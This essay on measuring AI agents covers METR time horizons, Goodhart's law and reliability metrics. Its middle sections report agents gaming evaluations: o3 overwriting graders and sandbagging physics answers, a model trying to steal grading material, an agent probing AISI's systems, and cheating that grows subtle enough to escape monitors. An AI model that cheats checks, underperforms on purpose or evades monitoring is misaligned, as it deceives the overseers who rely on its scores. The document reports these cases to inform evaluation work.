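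It isn't clear how often real AIs differ this much. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that a formula with the same β for every AI predicted new results better than METR's version on 11 of 12 measures. Either β is similar across AIs or METR has too little data to detect the differences. If β is the same for every AI, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about which AI is more reliable.

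The 50% is also easy to misread. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It was closer to the predictable agent of the previous section than to the erratic one. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If an AI's repeated runs at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

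The horizon is also not the length of time an agent can work by itself, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR wants long tasks to be coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at once.

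### Longer horizons are harder to measure

In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly every seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

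METR's older tasks had become too easy some months before. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours. When an AI passes nearly every task, a handful of failures determines where its curve crosses 50%, and small choices in the analysis start to affect the estimate. METR (2026) described one such case in March, a mistake in regularisation, which keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

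Writing longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but someone has to time people on them. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled labour, and some of those attempts would fail. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January to include 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

Changing the tasks also changes the results. The January suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the tasks were the same in both suites. METR thinks that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that it needs to define more carefully which tasks it wants to measure.

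Some work has no answer that a program can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but calculating a time horizon requires marking every run as a pass or a fail, and on these tasks that mark depends on someone's judgement.

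### How METR handles cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task by reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the task's purpose. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for these runs. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR has also rewritten or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on.

METR does not publish a general figure for how much this re-scoring changes a horizon, but the possible size of the effect can be calculated from the formula. Suppose an AI passes half of its runs on 8-hour tasks honestly and another tenth by cheating. Its success rate at 8 hours is 50% if the reviewers count the cheating runs as failures, 56% if they drop them, and 60% if they count them as passes. If the log-odds shift by the same amount at every task length, these three choices give horizons of 8, 10 and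 12 hours with β = 0.7, and 8, 12 and 18 hours with β = 0.35.

A modest amount of cheating can more than double the measured time horizon when the curve is flat. In June 2026, METR said it could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case Metavert discusses under cheating. Withholding the number was probably more useful to readers than picking one of several defensible values.

### Equal multiples and equal progress

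METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so every doubling of the time horizon takes up the same height. These doublings represent equal progress only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, an assumption built into METR's formula.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), fitted to the data. The curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore not much harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes.

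Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling inside the flat stretch and by 1 unit per doubling outside it. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or about 3.3 doublings, so they look identical on METR's chart. But an AI has to improve by only 0.33 units for the first and by 3.3 units for the second.

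The correction matters mostly for AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. But the tasks they studied only go up to about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason for the relation to stay straight beyond that. Going from 27 hours to 270 could be much easier or much harder than going from 2.7 to 27.

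Their statistical model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be better read as ability scores expressed in hours.

The horizon is therefore closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also estimates ability and difficulty together. The index doesn't need human completion times, so it can combine many more benchmarks, but its units mean nothing outside the index. Some analysts convert between the two. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Converting can't fix the problems with either scale. Lewis objects that the index's units need not be equal steps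 in ability, and the same is true of hours. Ten hours is twice as much human time as five, but an AI with a ten-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon.

### How wrong the hours could be

The human times are the weakest part of the data. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background that someone doing the job every day would have.

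An error of this kind affects the trend less than it affects the individual horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest.

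The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

The intervals around individual AIs' time horizons are wide even without such errors. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better. The chart shows change over several years well, but it is a poor way to rank two models released within a few months of each other.

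### Benchmark hours and office hours

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes are rarely penalized. Gary Marcus adds, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. That may be right, but a company that needs to know the current horizon at high reliability can't learn it from the trend.

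Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks can now be compared with records from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October figures, with each placed at the geometric mean of its range, gives a β of about 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam, who adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous or impossible requests, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer than these.

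Naam takes this as proof that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He is right about the size of the gap, but part of it arises because the two measurements are based on different people's working times. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster, by an estimate Naam mentions. METR's longest horizon, 27 hours, is about 12 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI, so this difference could account for most of the gap at a 50% success rate. The comparison is rough because the models and months differ.

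Timing alone can't explain the 33-fold difference at the 80% success level. Real work probably includes many short jobs that an agent fails for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or missing background. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. How long a job takes a person is only one of the things that make it hard for an AI, and it may matter less outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

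### What an overseer can do with a horizon

The best argument for the time horizon is that it gives warning. Suppose a government wants to have rules in place before AIs can do software tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours. Today's time horizon is 27 hours, so reaching 160 would take 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at the present rate. If today's figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by only about four months, because the horizon is doubling so quickly. A 10% change in the doubling time would move it by less than a month. These estimates assume that the trend continues, which is uncertain, but few other measures would let a legislator make them.

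The warning applies mainly to software and similar work with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics that mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by trial and error. It cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

A threshold in hours would be much harder to defend than a forecast. If a rule took effect at a horizon of 16 hours, the developer of Claude Mythos Preview could argue that the model was below the threshold and the regulator could argue that it was above, because the interval for its horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. They would then dispute METR's choice of tasks, its human times and its treatment of cheating. A horizon could still be a reason to examine a model more closely, provided the regulator can also examine models below the threshold.

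The time horizon estimates what an AI can do, not what it tends to do or what its deployer permits it to do, and better statistics would not make it a measure of conduct. METR tries to get the AI's best performance by choosing a suitable scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. Like training compute, the horizon is the same whether the airline lets the model draft refunds or pay them. Like a pass rate, it counts both a harmless stop and a deleted database as failures. Reviewers who read the flagged runs learn which agents cheat and how, but the chart leaves this out and gives only a number of hours.

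## What happens when agents and developers aim at the score

The cheating that METR's reviewers look for is one case of a general problem. A score that predicts good work fairly well may predict it much worse once people use it to choose, train or pay for agents. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

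### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. If a score is the agent's true quality plus random noise, the agents with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose that an airline's refund agents average 80 points, and that true quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same spread. An agent that scores 96 then has an expected true quality of 88, because on average half of its 16-point lead over the average is luck. The top scorer is still the best choice, but the airline should expect its true quality to be lower than its score.

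The damage depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. If very large errors are common enough, however, a higher score can go with lower quality among the top scorers. Tests of agents may be closer to this second case, because an agent that finds a bug in the grader can jump from 40 points to 100.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a measure outside the range where anyone has checked it. Among refund agents that take three to ten minutes per claim, the faster ones may well be better because they find the right booking on the first try. If the airline keeps selecting for speed, it may end up with an agent that takes 20 seconds and never opens the fare rules.

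Causal failure happens when someone raises the measure directly without changing anything else. Agents that read a claim carefully may also write long case notes. If the airline instructs its agent to write longer notes, the notes will get longer but the refunds will stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a grading model learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that grader then produces longer answers that are no better.

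Adversarial failure requires another party with different goals. A vendor who learns which 100 claims the airline uses can tune the agent to those claims, and an agent may interfere with the program that scores it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism aside because its models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, but by 2025 that was no longer safe to assume.

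### When pay depends on half the job

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model in 1991 that explains why the unmeasured part of a job can suffer so badly. In its simplest form, a worker spends m hours on a task that her employer can measure and u hours on one that he can't. Her pay is

pay = s + b·m

where s is a fixed salary and b is a bonus per measured hour. Her effort costs her C(m + u), which depends only on her total hours. If she moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, her cost stays the same and her pay rises by b. She will therefore keep moving hours until u is zero, and she will do so for any bonus above zero, however small.

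Suppose a clerk at the airline is content to work eight hours a day for her salary. Working longer tires her, which is as bad for her as losing 2.5 × (hours − 8)² dollars a day. She closes five claims an hour, each worth $10 to the airline, and two hours of identity checks a day prevent $400 of fraud. Without a bonus she has no reason to prefer either task, so she follows instructions and does both. If the airline offers her $1 per claim, she earns an extra $5 for each hour on claims and nothing extra for checks. She drops the checks and spends nine hours on claims, because beyond that the added fatigue would outweigh the added pay.

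| | No bonus | $1 per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on claims | 6 | 9 |
| Hours on identity checks | 2 | 0 |
| Claims closed | 30 | 45 |
| Value to the airline, after bonus and before salary | $700 | $405 |

The airline gets 50% more closed claims but is 42% worse off. If it could measure the checks, it could pay the same hourly rate for both tasks; otherwise it does better with the plain salary. The result is this extreme because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the clerk. A clerk who found claims boring or took pride in catching fraudsters would cut back on checks without giving them up.

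Reinforcement learning works somewhat like the bonus. Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, and if the grader scores only the refund, an identity check uses up steps and earns nothing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on what OpenAI's o3 model does when its human instructions and its grader conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. There is also some evidence that agents neglect quality. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an agent that METR ran on a small set of real software tasks often passed all the tests, but its code very rarely passed manual review.

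The analogy is weaker in other respects. A model earns no wage and gets no reward for its score on an outside test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats cheating on such tests as a sign of what the model learned during training. An agent can also keep habits that the score doesn't reward. Other training may have instilled them, and an identity check that takes one more database call barely competes with the scored work.

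The clerk does at least close 45 claims, but an agent may be able to raise the measure without doing the task at all. People can do this too, but METR knew of only one person who had cheated on its tasks the way models do, even though it paid people for high scores. METR adds that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally use them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends a related argument to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of doing a task with agents falls faster than the cost of checking the result, so individual firms profit from deploying work that nobody has verified. The model is theoretical, but the documented cases of cheating make its premise plausible.

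### How agents cheated and how people found out

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test transcripts with a tool built on language models. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents found published walkthroughs for hacking challenges and looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Other agents disabled checks or added code that worked only for the test. The reported rates are lower bounds. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating produced a success in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs. On an internal hacking benchmark, agents succeeded in 4.8% of runs by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

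METR found its first cases of cheating in 2025 because the scores were abnormally high. In one task, which asked o3 to write a fast program, its code found the correct answer the grader had already calculated, returned it and disabled the timing. In another run, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave full marks. METR then read every run of the affected tasks by hand and found many more attempts, which it had missed because a lot of them had failed. On pass-or-fail tasks, where cheating can't produce an abnormally high score, METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. It found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on its main set of tasks and in every run on one machine-learning task.

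Instructions against cheating did not help much. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and when METR asked it not to cheat. The figure was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, but with 20 runs per prompt, the increase could easily be chance. Ignorance of the user's intention doesn't explain the behaviour, since o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan for the fast program followed that intention.

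Later figures are much higher than CAISI's 0.1% on an older benchmark, though the models and tests differ. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on METR's own tests and on access to raw chains of thought from models at four companies. Rogero quotes its finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, often by trying to steal the grading material. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of code repair. The auditor judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution, though an auditing model can be wrong.

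In one case described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had misconfigured a hacking task so that no honest solution existed. The agent ended up running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and the institute learned of the attempt from a security alert. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently also began with agents trying to cheat on a test.

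METR also could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The horizon is about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The lower figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Excluding the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports.

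### Cheating rates and capability

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

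These rates do not follow capability. Astra and Fable can tie on the Artificial Analysis index, yet Fable cheated five times as often. Fable leads Astra by about 11 points on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, so ranking the two by that score gives the opposite order from ranking them by cheating. Even within Gray Swan's own safety tests, the best model differs from test to test. Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

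Studies comparing many models have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its hacking tests. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though OpenAI's models were the exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. Another study found that more capable models cheated less. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal, which would explain why the results vary by developer.

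A maximum cheating rate written into a contract would have the usual faults of a scalar metric. It gives a peek at an answer file the same weight as an attack on a server, and 25 scenarios cover few of the situations an agent will meet. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the figures will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, but such a race would make the rate a target.

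Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its runs and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so the measured rate is 8%. The developer then penalises every detected case during training. Afterwards the agent cheats in 6% of its runs, but so subtly that the monitor catches only 10% of those runs. The measured rate has dropped by more than 90%, to 0.6%, while actual cheating has dropped by 40%. METR warned of this in 2025 and suggested fixing the flaw in the grader instead of punishing the model for exploiting it. Astra's 0.8% may well reflect good conduct, but a buyer can't tell from the number alone.

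### Why developers aim at the score

Developers can get a flattering score even when the agent is honest. They can choose the setup, as OpenAI did when it relied on the more favourable of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. They can also train on tasks that resemble a known test. Some of this training is legitimate, since practice on refund claims should make an agent better at them, but the score will overstate how well the agent handles unfamiliar ones.

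Reporting the best of several variants is harder to spot. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions of a refund agent, each with a true pass rate of 90%. On 100 test claims, each version has a 5.8% chance of scoring 95 or better by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.942²⁰, or about 70%. The vendor can then truthfully report a score that meets the airline's contract, and the airline will get an agent that fails twice as often as it expected. A fresh test of the chosen version would usually expose this, as long as the vendor can't repeat that test and report only the best result.

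When a high number brings duties, developers have an incentive to keep it low. A developer planning a training run just above 10²⁶ operations has a reason to stop just below, and one facing a capability threshold has little reason to get the best possible performance out of its model. Models may also hold back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should therefore answer some incorrectly. A regulator who uses a score as a trigger has to worry about results that are too low as well as too high.

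### What better tests can fix

An obvious reply is that these are problems with bad tests, and that evaluators should build secure ones, keep them secret and replace them often. This reply has considerable merit. R&D World notes that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives benchmark designers a checklist of eight recurring flaws and presents a system that uses coding agents to search for them. Evaluators can also block access to answers. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, cites a case in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks cut a model's performance by about 15%.

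Hiding the grader probably helps too. METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the entire scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. They found that held-out tests, which the agents couldn't see, added very little to the detection of cheating, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting it in clear cases.

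Security has to keep improving, because agents look for other routes when evaluators close one. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands when certain GitHub actions were blocked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero's summary, models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Good behaviour on one test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on a harder one.

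Rotation prevents agents and developers from learning particular answers, but it makes trends harder to follow, as the changes to METR's task suite showed. Rotation is also expensive and takes time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the computing costs of good security benchmarks are becoming prohibitive, and that some testers now get days with a new model, down from weeks.

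Secure, secret and rotating tests work best against adversarial failure, and fresh tasks also remove some of the luck in a selected score. These tests can't reward conduct that the grader doesn't measure. For example, if an agent that handles claims skips identity checks, testing it on new claims every month won't reveal the problem unless some of the claims come from impostors.

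## Using several measures in place of one

An airline that wants its refund agent to check identities can measure how often the agent does so and report that separately from its accuracy. Unlike in a weighted index, high accuracy then can't make up for skipped checks. The airline still needs a rule for choosing an agent based on the two numbers.

### Choosing without a total

Take the careful and hasty agents from the earlier comparison and add an older one that the airline already uses.

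| | Accuracy | Speed | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Hasty agent | 98 | 96 | 51 |
| Older agent | 88 | 74 | 93 |

The older agent is worse than the careful one in every column, so the airline can eliminate it without deciding how much speed matters compared with accuracy. This rule needs very little judgement, but it becomes less useful as more measures are added. If the measures are unrelated, the chance that a given agent beats another on all of them is 1 in 8 with three measures and 1 in 4,096 with twelve.

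An airline that pays refunds automatically might also set a minimum score of 90 for identity checks. The hasty agent would then fail, however fast it is. Minimums suit conduct that high scores elsewhere can't make up for, but each one adds a chance of rejecting a good agent through bad luck. If a good agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each of twelve minimums in a short test, it will miss at least one 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²).

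A second airline, whose clerks repeat every identity check, does not need that minimum. It might give accuracy a weight of 0.6, speed 0.3 and identity checks 0.1, which puts the hasty agent ahead by 92.7 to 87.5. A third airline, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, would prefer the careful agent by 90 to 78.8. Each total is again a single number, but each airline chose the weights to fit its own work and can still see the separate scores.

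### Accuracy against cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used elimination on a large scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

For each benchmark, they plotted accuracy against cost and drew a frontier through the best accuracy available at each budget. An agent is off the frontier if another does at least as well for less money, or if splitting the tasks between two others would do better at the same cost. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

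With only two measures, elimination removed most of the candidates, but which ones it removed depended on whether the researchers measured cost in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks using dollars and in three using tokens. Dollar prices also change quickly, and OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort with the same model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. They write in their abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong, because the 21 include ties and chance would produce about 18 if effort made no difference. The result better supports the conclusion that extra reasoning often isn't worth paying for. It also comes from 2025 models on particular tasks. On ARC-AGI-3's standard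 harness, more effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score to over three times what it was at lower effort.

### Measuring reliability

Accuracy and cost still don't show whether an agent will behave the same way tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

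| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost? | Run each task five times and compare |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed if tools fail, data formats change or the request has different wording? | Divide accuracy under each disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Ask for a confidence score after each task |
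| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how seriously? | Have a language model check the transcripts |

The score for consistency of results is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The predictable agent from the earlier example scores 1. The erratic one, with a 0.6 chance of success on every task, would score 0.04 over very many runs. With only five runs per task, it would average about 0.23, because luck would make results on some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without accuracy shown beside it.

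Two more consistency metrics compare the agent's steps across runs. One measures differences in how often it uses each type of action, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. A fourth measures how much the agent's use of time, money and other resources varies between runs.

Predictability has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the airline no help in choosing which claims to send to a clerk. The overall predictability score covers both parts:

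1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always states 90% gets 0.91. One that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% gets only 0.76, although its confidence is just as useless for sorting claims. Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, and this one isn't entirely.

The safety score is 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 10% of its runs therefore ties at 0.975 with one that has high-severity violations in 2.5%. The worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, whereas in the earlier example a deleted database cost 5,000 times as much as a harmless stop. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety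 out of their overall average and treat it as a hard constraint, so that good consistency can't hide rare disasters. An airline that adopted the score would still want its own severity weights.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, and barely visible on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks that require web browsing. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Many models remained sensitive to the wording of a request.

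One objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent. Their results give the objection some support, because reliability tended to rise with accuracy on τ-bench. The evidence is also limited. They used one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 τ-bench tasks, after other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

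One proposal is that organisations set minimums for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, and raise them for agents with more autonomy.

### Models that guess

The rankings that buyers see most often can also hide large differences in conduct. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm mentioned earlier, asks models factual questions and records whether they admit to not knowing an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

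wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer).

It is a guessing rate, because it leaves out the questions that the model got right.

GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At maximum effort, Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm changed its question set in October, so later rates aren't strictly comparable. On the new set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of such questions and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. Carbon also led the index until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

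Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new questions, with 68% right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. That is a guessing rate of 69%, or 22 of every 32 questions it did not get right. The same arithmetic gives Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. Choosing Fable over Carbon would give about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile only if a right answer does nearly twice as much good as a wrong one does harm. That might not be true for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues recount how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling.

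The Intelligence Index includes guessing, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a weight of only 5%, so the 58-point gap between Fable's and Carbon's guessing rates changes the index by about three points. A buyer who cares about wrong answers has to look at the separate measure.

### Levels of autonomy

All these measures describe how well an agent works or behaves. Some researchers also want to grade how much it may do without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

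1. As an operator, the user makes the plans and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no other control.

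Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every step. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to act. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency, because a calculator is its only tool.

One proposal is for an independent body to certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. The certificate would cover a particular model, its prompts and tools, and its environment, and a change to any of them would require a new review. Unlike a compute threshold, the certificate would distinguish a refund agent that works all night on its own from one that waits for a clerk's approval.

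Their method for testing the level is less convincing. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and the testers then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration, in that order, until it reaches a set pass rate. Its level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low autonomy level even though it acts alone.

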